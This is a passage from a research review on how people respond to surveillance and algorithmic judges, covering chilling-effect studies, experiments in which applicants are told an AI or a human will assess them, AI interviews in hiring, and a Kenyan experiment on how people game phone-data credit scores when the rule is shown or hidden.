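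The promise of encryption had no detectable effect. The economic models implied that a credible promise would remove the fear, but this one may not have been credible, since Karpa paid participants through their phone numbers and Kazakhstan requires people to register SIM cards with identity documents. Karpa suggests a different reason, that people react more to losing privacy than to gaining it. Workers on a freelance marketplace could likewise disbelieve an assurance that days off don't count.

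### Studies that found little or no chill

Festic and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Stubenvoll and Binder taught 500 students in Austria, most of them women, either facts about data collection or ways to protect themselves. Neither lesson significantly changed what the students did, and those who learned facts reported fewer chilling effects over time. In the Swiss experiment, however, people became more cautious after reading articles about data collection. Those articles often described a threat, while the Austrian lessons explained a system, and the Swiss researchers measured reactions immediately. News that a scorer has harmed somebody may therefore have a different effect from an explanation of how it works.

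Mak, Koo and Rojas surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after a national security law took effect. They found no direct fall in political expression on Facebook. Government opponents were more afraid of the law, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully and became more politically engaged. The survey would have missed opponents who had left the city or stopped answering questions. Even so, the result shows that fear does not always silence people, especially when they can choose who sees what they write.

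In Germany, Maaß, Wortelker and Rott examined more than 7 million comments on ten Facebook pages around the time a law against online hate speech came into force. The share of deleted comments rose slightly, but they found no other sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments. Self-censorship by a few cautious commenters would be hard to detect in totals that large.

Published studies tend to find a chilling effect, but usually a small one, as Daoust-Braun and colleagues note. The best experiments measure how people who already assume that someone collects their data react to one more reminder of it. If these people have been holding back for years, the experiments miss most of the effect.

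### Being recorded is not being ranked

The main difference for someone facing a scorer is that silence may not be safe. A person who worries about a security agency gains nothing from the agency by posting more, so if they keep quiet they lose only the chance to say what they wanted. But a scorer often rewards activity. A freelancer who stops taking contracts has no new work to replace the old contracts that drop out of the score, and someone who never borrows builds no repayment record. Fear can then make people do more. If a courier accepts a badly paid order at midnight out of fear, a study that counts only missing behaviour will record that courier as unaffected.

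Penney's account handles this case better than the older one, because it covers what people do as well as what they avoid. But Penney assumes that blending in is safest. That suits a scorer with a threshold, such as a lender that wants borrowers to look like people who repay, or a platform that suspends accounts with unusual behaviour. It suits a ranking less well, because people who look like everyone else get an average position. Job applicants competing for one post and video makers competing for attention have reason to copy the winners instead.

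The feared penalty also differs. People who feel watched fear something severe, unlikely and far off, and most never learn whether their fear was justified. A scorer imposes smaller losses sooner and more often, such as a drop in ranking or a rejected loan. False fears might therefore fade faster among gig workers and creators, who get quick feedback, than among people who avoid Wikipedia articles. Borrowers and applicants are more like the people in the surveillance studies.

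The size of the effect may also depend on the stakes, but it's unclear whether higher stakes make it larger or smaller. Freelancers who depend on a platform have more to lose from a mistake, and some limit their activity for that reason, but they can't afford to leave. In a survey that Festic and colleagues cite, younger people were unwilling to change their media use because they depended on their phones. None of these experiments puts anyone's income at risk, so we can't use an effect of 0.17 on a comfort scale to predict how many jobs a freelancer will turn down.

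Penney expects fear of a penalty to matter most when surveillance or enforcement is aimed at an individual. A scorer that gives each person a number fits this description, so scored people may be acting out of fear as well as copying others. Researchers could test which has more influence by randomly telling some freelancers on a platform that a certain act carries no penalty, and others that most successful freelancers do it. If the first message changed behaviour more, fear would be the better explanation.

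### Staying out of the records

The closest evidence on withdrawal concerns institutions that keep records. Levy describes a study in which the sociologist Sarah Brayne used a large survey that followed young Americans over time. People who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were later less likely to have ties to banks, employers, hospitals and schools. They were no less involved in religious and volunteer groups, which rarely keep formal records. Brayne suggests that they avoided places where information might reach the police.

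Exclusion could explain some of the gap. An employer may turn down an applicant with a conviction, while a volunteer group may not ask about one. Hospitals are stronger evidence of avoidance, because they have less reason to turn away a patient for having been arrested. Levy adds that the finding is hard to reconcile with Penney's theory, since people who avoid banks and regular jobs become less like everyone else. Avoiding banks can also affect a borrower's score, because someone who stays away for fear of records has none to show when they later need a loan, and a lender may treat that as a risk.

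Levy's own fieldwork covers long-haul truck drivers in the United States, who since 2017 have had to install devices that log their driving hours. Many believed that the devices sent data to the police constantly. Inspectors actually check the logged hours at the roadside, though the devices often also send location and speed to the driver's employer in real time. The drivers knew the legal limit on hours, but many were wrong about who received the data. Some left the trade, while others tampered with the devices or found ways to avoid detection. Leaving is not necessarily a chilling effect, because an accurate log would also reduce the income of a driver who used to exceed the legal hours.

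People who decide not to apply for a job are harder to count than truck drivers who quit, because no employer has a record of them. An employer could get a rough estimate by adding a notice about automated screening to a random half of its job adverts and comparing how many people start and finish an application. It would also need to compare applicants' qualifications, since deterring only weak candidates would mean something different from deterring strong ones.

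Vetting of social media, where an employer or a border agency reads an applicant's posts, resembles the surveillance studies more closely. It judges ordinary expression, and silence is usually safer than it is in a ranking. Interviews in *Qualitative Evidence on Chilling Effects* (Kappeler, Festic and Latzer, 2022) suggest that people are also cautious in online dating and shopping. Researchers could use Penney's Wikipedia method to compare how the public posts of likely applicants and of people with no plans to apply change after an agency announces a vetting policy. They would have to collect the earlier posts before the announcement, because applicants may delete them. Deletion is also risky for applicants, because a reviewer may find an empty account more suspicious than an ordinary one, as Levy's point about evasion implies.

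## Experiments that change who does the judging

The surveillance experiments reminded people that they might be recorded, but nobody scored what they did. In another group of experiments, everyone expects to be judged, and the researchers vary only whether participants are told that the judge is an AI or a human. Participants don't receive the scoring rule, so any difference between the groups must come from what people assume an AI rewards or from how they feel about being judged by one. Some job applicants are in the same position, because laws in places such as New York City and Illinois require employers to tell them when they use AI in the assessment.

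### The AI assessment effect

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) reported 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They predicted an "AI assessment effect", in which people expect an AI to give more weight to analysis than to emotion and intuition, and describe themselves to match.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached an unspecified task. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI agreed more strongly with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" (an average of 6.00, against 5.59 for those who expected a person). They agreed less with statements about going by their feelings (4.20 against 4.82). The two groups differed much more in their beliefs about the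 judge, with participants rating the AI's interest in analytical qualities at 5.79 and the person's at 4.19.

People also try to impress human judges, so another study added a group who described themselves with no mention of a judge. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 among people who expected a human judge and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. The increase was more than twice as large with the AI as with the human. Zuboff's test for conformity requires a baseline like this, which fieldwork can rarely supply, but the study provides one only for how people talk about themselves, not for how they solve problems.

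The effect also appeared in a sample of 1,166 people chosen to resemble the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Goergen and colleagues checked whether the effect varied with people's knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI, experience of job applications, personality and other traits. Only age made a statistically significant difference, with a weaker effect among older people. They tested more than a dozen traits, so chance alone could easily have produced one such result.

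### Who would be selected

Goergen and colleagues calculated that 27% of participants who described themselves twice, at least four days apart, would get a job if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. They assumed an employer that accepts anyone who scores above 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking.

The result depends on that threshold. People who faced both judges averaged 6.00 under the AI and 5.52 under the human, so a threshold of 6 falls between many people's two answers. Nearly everyone would pass a threshold of 3 under either judge. Goergen and colleagues report similar patterns at the other thresholds they had planned to test. But at any threshold, some people would pass under one judge and not the other by chance, because few people answer the same questionnaire identically twice. The share who would pass only under the human judge would help show how much of the 27% is noise.

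The calculation also assumes that the employer keeps the same threshold whoever does the judging. An employer with ten vacancies would probably hire the ten highest scorers instead. As in Björkegren and colleagues' model, if all applicants raised their scores by the same amount, the same ten would get the jobs. The 27% therefore shows that a modest shift can move many people above a fixed threshold, but it doesn't predict how many people an employer would wrongly hire.

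### Freelancers and a ranking task

Goergen and colleagues also tested the idea with real freelancers. They posted the same event-planning job on Upwork twice, stating in one advert that an AI would assess applications and in the other that a human would. They invited 1,861 freelancers, each to only one advert, and asked applicants to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Across the 278 usable applications, the average rating was 4.41 for the AI advert and 4.02 for the human one.

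Applicants facing the AI sounded more analytical by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen applicant facing the AI would sound more analytical than one from the other group about 57 times out of 100. The margin of error runs from almost no effect (0.01) to about twice the estimate (0.49). Upwork's system prevented random assignment, so the researchers alternated batches of invitations.

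Another problem is that the study counts only people who applied. If some intuitive freelancers saw that an AI would judge them and ignored the invitation, the average in the AI group would rise even if nobody changed how they described themselves. That would be closer to a chilling effect than conformity. The online experiments mostly avoid this problem because they assigned people to a judge after they had agreed to take part.

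People can rate themselves highly on every quality on a scale, so Goergen and colleagues designed a task that forced a trade-off. Participants competing for places in an exclusive research pool ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The positions of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they all come first, 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed and 26 if they all come last. A lower total means that participants presented themselves as more analytical. The table shows the median totals in four studies that used the task.

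| Participants | AI judge | Human judge | Additional group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 16 | 18 | None |
| 2,321 | 18 | 20 | AI judge, after writing about why their expectations of it might be wrong: 20 |
| 2,370 | 19 | 20 | AI judge, after writing about why it might value emotion and intuition: 21 |
| 2,330 | 18 | 20 | AI judge in the first stages, human final decision: 19 |

In every study, people facing the AI ranked analytical qualities higher than people facing a human did. The usual gap was two points, equivalent to moving one analytical quality up past two intuitive ones. In the last three studies, people facing a human leaned towards intuition, while those facing an AI were close to balanced. So the AI mostly led people to play down their intuition, and the typical participant did not claim to be mainly analytical.

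### Questioning the belief

If people adjust because of what they believe about AI, changing the belief should change the adjustment. Goergen and colleagues tested this in two studies. In one, some participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Their rankings then matched those of people facing a human. In the other, participants read that it was "a misjudgment" to think an algorithm can't process emotions, and had to write down a reason why it might focus on emotions. They then ranked analytical qualities even lower than people facing a human did.

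This is the paper's best evidence that beliefs drive the effect, but beliefs and behaviour did not change to the same extent. In a separate test, the general writing exercise closed only about half the gap between people's beliefs about the AI and about the human, yet it closed the whole gap in the rankings. The specific exercise closed the gap in beliefs but pushed the rankings past those made for a human judge. Participants may have taken the exercises as hints about what the judge would reward and followed them. If so, an employer that corrected applicants' beliefs this way could replace one distortion with another.

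Many participants also quit when they reached the writing page. In the first of these studies, 196 people dropped out of the writing group, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups. In the second, 144 dropped out, compared with 31 and 34. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to follow the instructions, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than in the other studies.

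### Adding a human at the end

Some employers tell applicants that they use AI but that a person makes the final decision. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership, gives Salesforce, Nvidia and Philip Morris International as examples. When Goergen and colleagues tested this wording, the median result fell halfway between those for an AI and for a human.

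People apparently tried to please both judges. The wording left unclear whether the AI could reject applicants before a human saw them. If it could, applicants would need to satisfy it just as much as if it were the only judge. Applicants who relax because a human makes the final decision may be mistaken about at which stage most rejections happen.

### Writing captions for ChatGPT

People can easily call themselves analytical to suit a judge. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) tested whether the judge also changes the quality of their work. In November 2024, the researchers paid 208 people in the United States to caption 20 photographs of daily life in 150 to 400 characters each. About half were told that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. Everyone knew the three criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and earned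 an extra dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Because the bonus depended on rank, a lenient judge would not have made it easier to earn.

Both ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, so the researchers could see how each judge rated captions written for the other.

| | Written for a human | Written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
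| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from the students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |

On average, each judge preferred the captions written for the other. This is partly because longer captions got better grades. An extra 100 characters added about one point to the students' grades and half a point to ChatGPT's. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, which should have added about 0.22 points to the students' grades, but the students graded them only 0.10 points higher. Almog and colleagues estimate that, at the same length, the captions written for ChatGPT were worse by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on who graded and how.

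Whether this should worry a client depends on what the client wants. If the extra length is padding, comparing captions of equal length is fair. But effort was one of the criteria, and people can show effort by writing more. A client who relied on the students' grades would have received marginally better captions from the people writing for ChatGPT.

Almog and colleagues suspect that people wrote less for human judges because they thought humans would prefer concise captions. If so, the participants were wrong, because the student judges rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. People can hold false beliefs about human judges too, even though they have much more experience with humans than with algorithms.

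Pasting, the study's proxy for the use of outside tools such as chatbots, nearly doubled under the AI judge. But 26 participants, who each pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, produced roughly three-quarters of all the pasted captions. The group with the AI judge pasted about 200 more captions than the other group, which is as many as ten or eleven such people would produce. A larger study could help tell how much of the increase came from the judge and how much came from chance differences in who was in each group.

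The participants may also have cared less about impressing a machine. When asked how happy a high score from their judge made them, participants with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5 and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. Goergen and colleagues also found that people facing an AI reported investing less effort. If people put in less effort because an AI's approval means less to them, publishing the rule would not fix it, because they are not conforming to a guess about the rule.

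Employers still have a strong financial reason to use AI judges. Grading all the captions cost $6,480 with the students, and $11.67 plus a day of programming with ChatGPT.

### Giving up a sure reward

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether people would give something up because of an AI's prediction even when it was too late to change that prediction. Their four studies, with 1,305 participants, used an adapted version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from philosophy.

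In their version, you can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. Before you choose, an AI predicts what you will do. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. You don't know the prediction, and your choice can't change what is in the box.

The argument for taking both boxes is that you always earn a dollar more. You get $4 instead of $3 if Box B is full, and $1 instead of nothing if it's empty. The other argument is that your choice is evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, and people who take both usually find it empty. By this reasoning, if the AI is right with probability p, taking only Box B is worth 3p dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − p), so Box B alone is better when p is above two-thirds.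 Philosophers disagree about which argument is correct.

Naito and Shirado did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions. In the first study, 41% of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, and 26% did when a random wheel filled the box. In the second, 45% took only Box B with one version of the AI, 42% with another in which they first talked to a chatbot that claimed to know what they would do next, and about 15% with a random generator. The chat made no detectable difference.

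Faith in the AI can't fully explain these choices. In the second study, participants thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time. Even under the argument for taking only Box B, that choice is worth more only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62%, Box B alone is worth $1.86, while both boxes are worth $2.14. People who took only Box B had about as much confidence in the AI as people who took both. Some who took only Box B said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected, but if they had succeeded, the box would have been empty. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to take only Box B. So some participants probably deferred to the prediction, while others were gambling or had misread the game.

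In another study, 303 people read stories closer to everyday life. In one, a freelancing platform has already given priority for a well-paid task to freelancers it predicted would apply for that task alone, and the reader must decide whether to apply for a guaranteed, low-paid task as well. Across the three stories, 26.7% of people gave up the guaranteed benefit when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had. People were therefore deferring to predictors in general, not only to AI.

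The last study repeated the game five times and showed people the result each time. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Anyone who took only Box B got nothing and saw the prediction fail. The share taking only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the final one, about twice the share in the second study's random condition. The effect therefore persisted after some failed predictions, though not everyone saw five failures, because people who took both boxes saw a correct prediction.

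The AI always predicted that the other half would take only Box B, so taking both always paid $4. Even so, the share who took only Box B, for $3, did not fall. Across both groups, people's confidence in the AI stayed at around 58%. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, which could look like an improvement in the AI but happened because more people began to do what it predicted.

Real scorers usually keep collecting data on the people they score. A freelancer who turns down a small job today may change a platform's predictions about them tomorrow, so turning it down can make sense. Naito and Shirado deliberately removed that reason from their design, which isolates the influence of the prediction but makes the results a poor guide to how often freelancers give up work under a live ranking.

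### Job interviews with an AI voice

Few of these participants had much to lose. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied people applying for real jobs through PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed 40,103 applicants, human recruiters interviewed 13,557, and 13,396 could choose between the two.

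The agent began by saying that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and decide. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills.

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

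Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer, which is about one more offer for every 100 applications, and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. A revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The company's recruiters had mostly expected AI interviews to be worse.

Part of the rise in offers may come from the recruiters rather than the applicants. Recruiters scored both the interviews they had conducted themselves and those the AI had conducted, and they knew which were which. However, among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the others. If recruiters had simply been generous to the AI group, they should have hired weaker people, who would be more likely to leave. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid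 advisory post at the company, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment changed who asked the questions but not who made the decision. It is closest to the condition in which Goergen and colleagues promised a human final decision, so it can't show how applicants behave when an AI decides. Jabarian and Henkel didn't measure whether applicants presented themselves as more analytical, but they found that those interviewed by the AI asked fewer questions and made fewer small signals of agreement. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, these applicants also spoke more directly and used fewer filler words. Applicants may have adapted to a machine, or the AI's regular turn-taking may have left less room for small talk.

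### Why most applicants chose the AI

Of the applicants who could choose and did so, 78% picked the AI. This looks very different from the distrust of algorithms that gig workers describe, but convenience may explain much of it. Applicants could talk to the AI at any time, even right after receiving the invitation. The way the company offered the choice may also have mattered. If remote applicants did not choose in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Among remote applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of in-person applicants, whom recruiters asked directly.

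About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. In a survey that 14% of the invited applicants completed, people rated the AI interviews as less natural than human interviews but similarly fair. Reports of gender discrimination were less common after AI interviews (3.3% against 6.0%), although only a few dozen people reported any.

People who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the tests than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6 for language and 47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skills. Weaker applicants may have thought an AI would be easier to impress or less embarrassing to talk to.

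That pattern makes the choice informative to the employer, so an option that seems to give applicants more control can become another basis for judging them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used the experiment's data to model what happens if employers take the choice into account. In their model, employers and stronger applicants gain, while weaker applicants do worse than if the company had assigned interviewers at random. This holds even if applicants know their choice counts.

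### Real applicants who expected an AI judge

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, came closer to changing the judge. In 2024 they advertised technology jobs in the United States and received about 3,300 applications. They invited 2,535 randomly chosen applicants to record answers to five questions on a widely used interview website. Half learned that an AI would evaluate the recording, and half that humans would.

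Expecting an AI to do the judging made little difference to whether people went ahead. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower in the AI group, but given the margin of error, the true effect could be a fall of about 7 points or none at all.

The format of the interview mattered much more. Only 40% of applicants who had to record themselves did so, while 68% of those invited to a live online interview took part and 85% of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest did so. The live interview group had only 94 people, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Women were about 5 points less likely than men to complete a recording, although they were just as likely to click the link. A separate experiment with 606 people suggested that applicants saw recorded interviews as less fair and expected more competition in them. If applications fall after an employer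 switches to recorded, AI-scored interviews, the recording is probably more to blame than the AI.

Completion rates show who withdrew, and the recordings could also show how the remaining applicants presented themselves. If the AI assessment effect holds in real hiring, applicants who expected an AI should have talked more about data and logic, and less about people and instinct, than those who expected a human. Comparing their transcripts would be a stronger test than another questionnaire, because the applicants wanted the job and had to describe things they had actually done.

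### From questionnaires to real hiring

The effect may be smaller in real interviews than in questionnaires. Moving a number on a scale is easier than inventing a history of analytical work for an interviewer who may ask about it. People on Prolific also fill in many questionnaires, and may be quicker than other applicants to notice what researchers seem to want. But real applicants have more to gain from guessing correctly and more time to prepare.

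The little evidence from real applicants suggests a weak link between suspecting an algorithmic judge and changing behaviour. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test without being told who would assess it. Most suspected that an algorithm was at least partly responsible, and those with stronger suspicions said they had adapted their behaviour more. But the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in reported adaptation. The survey also shows that not disclosing an AI judge doesn't prevent people from suspecting one.

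All these beliefs are about the AI systems people knew at the time. Several of Goergen and colleagues' studies described the judge only as an "algorithm", which may suggest a calculator more than a chatbot that can discuss feelings. Almog and colleagues used GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in late 2024. Someone who has since spent months talking to a more capable assistant may expect something different from an AI judge, so people could keep adjusting their behaviour but in a different direction.

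For an employer, the average size of the effect matters less than how much it varies between applicants, because those who guess what an AI scores highly move ahead of equally good candidates who don't. The studies provide little evidence about this variation, apart from weak evidence that younger people adjust more. Researchers would need to measure the same applicants several times under both human and AI judges to separate lasting differences between people from ordinary variation in their answers.

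## Experiments that reveal the score or the rule

Participants in the AI-judge experiments didn't see a scoring rule, so those studies can't show how people respond to one. Other researchers have shown some participants the rule or their own score and withheld it from the rest. The most detailed of these experiments imitates a lender's credit score.

### Credit scores made from phone data

Digital lenders in Kenya offer small loans through an app that records how applicants use their phones, and a machine-learning model turns this record into a credit score. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding.

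Borrowers were already acting on theories about these scores. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed hoping to get a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in a mobile money account. This could be improvement, if the habit makes them better able to repay, or gaming, if they withdraw the money once the loan arrives.

Bloomberg reported that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals over several months, worked out its rule, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Keeping the rule secret did little to stop someone who could run 30 trials at once, but it still hid the rule from honest borrowers with one phone and one record.

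Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), whose economic model of gaming was described earlier, built an app that imitates these lenders. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid prizes instead. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* reports the results for 1,557 adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's phone use, such as calls, texts, apps and battery level. Every week it offered a "challenge" with a cash reward. The average payment was close to the size of a typical digital loan at the time, about $4.80.

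The early challenges paid for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. In the final stage, one challenge offered people up to 1,000 shillings ($10) if the app predicted from their phone use that they were high earners. Other challenges used seven more characteristics, including marital status and performance on an intelligence test. The researchers randomly chose who saw the rule.

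People in the hidden group learned only which characteristic the app was looking for and how much they could earn. People in the second group also saw the formula in plain language. One version started from 200 shillings, deducted 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, and added 5 for every 10 calls made. The second group could also move sliders to see how more calls or fewer texts would change their payment.

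Everyone accepted the week's challenge before learning what it was, so the type of challenge could not affect who accepted. Nobody who had seen the rule for a characteristic later received the same challenge with the rule hidden.

In the final stage, the right payment depended on a characteristic that the researchers had already measured, and making more calls that week did not make anyone richer or more intelligent. Every response to the score was therefore gaming. This makes the experiment a good test of how secrecy affects gaming, but it leaves out the improvement that a real lender might hope for.

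### Which behaviours were cheap to change

The early challenges showed how much people would change a behaviour for a given payment, and the researchers used this to estimate how much effort and money each change took. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. The table applies the estimates to someone with a typical ability to game the algorithm who does ten more of a given activity in a week.

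| Behaviour | Estimated cost of ten more in a week |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 2 cents |
| Texts received | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 56 cents |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 97 cents |
| Different people who send a text | $3.02 |

In this model, making 20 more calls would cost 96 cents, four times as much as making ten more. People could generally change what they sent more easily than what they received, and texts more easily than calls. Complicated patterns were harder to change than simple counts. Payment had almost no effect on average call length or on how much time people spent near the research centre.

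Participants sometimes had help from other people. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to call them. A score that counts only incoming contact can therefore still be gamed, though this requires other people's cooperation.

A phone's average battery level was one of the best predictors of income or intelligence, and also one of the easiest features to change, since anyone can charge their phone more often. A lender that chose features only for their predictive power would probably pick it. Leaving out every feature that is easy to change would avoid this problem, but in the researchers' simulations it also removed useful information, and in extreme cases left nothing that could predict the characteristic.

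People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, and most of this difference had no identifiable source. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier than the rest, but that estimate is fragile. In the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeated the calculation many times with only one paid week per person. The results varied widely, and on average the technically skilled people found gaming harder. A lender therefore couldn't rely on technical skill to tell who would game its score.

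### Guessing how a high earner uses a phone

For each challenge, the researchers estimated how people changed the behaviours that counted and checked whether each change went in the direction the rule rewarded.

| Estimated changes in behaviour | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| In the rewarded direction | 38.5% | 75.4% |
| In the rewarded direction and statistically significant | 14.0% | 16.7% |
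| In the opposite direction | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| In the opposite direction and statistically significant | 21.1% | 3.5% |

Most single estimates were not significant, so they are weak evidence of how people responded to any particular challenge. But if people had ignored the challenges, only about 5% of the estimates should have looked significant, half of them in each direction. With the rule hidden, about 35% did, and most of those went the wrong way. So people who could not see the rule still changed how they used their phones and, more often than not, lowered their own scores. (The published shares for the shown rule add up to 101%, so one of them is slightly off.)

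The estimates are not independent, because the same people took part in many challenges and people who send more texts usually receive more too. A few widely shared habits could therefore account for many of the wrong-way results. For example, if people tried to look successful by using their phones more, they would have moved the wrong way on every rule that deducted money for texts. This explanation is a guess, because phone records don't show what people believed.

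The rule for income shows why guessing was hard. It added 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. Few people would associate high earners with receiving texts but not sending them. The concept of a "high earner" comes readily to mind, but Popowski and colleagues found that people predict an algorithm well only if they also apply the concept the way the algorithm does.

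The weights also depend on what else the rule counts. In a separate analysis that used ten behaviours to predict income, more texts overall predicted a higher income, while more weekday texts and more evening texts each predicted a lower one. None of the three relationships was statistically reliable. Someone who correctly noticed that richer friends texted a lot could still have guessed the wrong sign for a weight.

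In the income challenge, people in the hidden group made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts than in weeks without a challenge. People who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these changes was statistically significant, since each group had fewer than 100 weeks of data. If these estimates are accurate, and texts received are also counted, the changes would have cost each person in the hidden group about 7 cents and earned each person in the other group about 15 cents.

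These amounts are tiny next to the advertised $10. The income rule started everyone at about $3, and each behaviour changed the payment only slightly. A minute's call cost about 4 cents and earned 0.63 cents, so anyone who paid by the minute lost money by making extra calls. People could discover this by using the sliders, while the group that couldn't see the rule knew only that they might earn $10. Disclosing a rule can therefore help people game it, but it can also discourage them by showing how little they would earn.

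### What openness cost the scorer

The researchers judged each rule by comparing what people received with what they would have received if the app had known the characteristic itself. For intelligence, that would have been $10 for people above the median test score and nothing for everyone else. They measured error as the typical gap between the two payments, giving large gaps more weight.

Across all eight characteristics, a rule built with a standard method had an error of $3.78 when it was hidden and $4.64 when people could see it, an increase of 23% (margin of error about 11% to 35%).

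The researchers also built rules that accounted for gaming. They used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond to each possible rule, then chose the rule with the smallest error after that predicted response. For income, the new rule cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.40 cents to 0.11 and ignored texts received. It added a small deduction for evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change, and kept most of the weight on calls. The best-response formula predicts that a typical person would send 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule but only 3 fewer under the new one.

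When people could see the redesigned rules, the error was $4.13, 9.3% more than with the standard rules kept secret. The redesign removed more than half of the error added by showing people the rules. For income alone, the redesigned rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

The redesign worked mainly because it allowed for differences in people's ability to game the score. When the researchers left the unexplained part of those differences out of their model, it predicted the errors no better than a model that assumed nobody would game. This supports the prediction that gaming damages a score mainly when some people can do it more easily than others.

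*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) gives lower estimates of the loss from transparency than the versions of the paper immediately before and after it.

| Version | Standard rules | Rules designed to allow for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 23% | About 8% |
| July 2023, all characteristics | 17% | 6% |
| July 2023, income and intelligence only | 3% | Almost nothing |
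| October 2025, all characteristics | 23% | 9.3% |

The redesigned rules lost much less in every version, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the percentages. The choice of characteristics matters more than the choice of version. Four of the eight characteristics were measures of phone activity, such as how many texts someone had sent in their first week. Rules for predicting those would probably rely on texting, which is easy to change. Income and intelligence were barely predictable from phone use to begin with.

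Phone use was almost useless for predicting intelligence. The correct payment was always $10 or nothing, so paying everybody $5 would have been wrong by exactly $5 each time. The standard rule's expected error was $4.97, even if nobody gamed it. Revealing a rule like this does the scorer little harm because the rule has little accuracy to lose. A lender with years of repayment records has much more information to protect, and the Kenyan percentages can't show how much of it would remain useful after publication.

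Secrecy reduced the scorer's error in this experiment but raised the lender's error rate in the simulated loan market of Ghalme and colleagues. Even the redesigned rules had an error 11% higher when people could see them ($4.13 against $3.71). The two results can both be right because the simulated borrowers fell short of a raised approval threshold that they couldn't see, while the Kenyan payments had no such threshold. The right payment in Kenya also never depended on what people did that week, so any response to the rule only added error. A lender that approves or refuses outright, and has raised its threshold because it expects gaming, is closer to the simulated market.

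### Did people game as much as expected?

Gaming was milder than almost everyone predicted, including the researchers. Their model implied that the error of the standard rules would more than double once people saw them, from $3.66 to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. The model was more accurate for the redesigned rules, predicting an error of $4.02 when the actual error was $4.13.

The researchers also asked 13 experts and 158 workers from the online task site Mechanical Turk how Kenyan phone owners would respond to payments for particular behaviours. These outsiders made the same mistake, generally expecting the behaviours to be easier to change than they were. One thought that Kenyans would "treat it like a second job". Their answers correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). A lender that keeps its rule secret because it expects widespread gaming may be making the same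 error.
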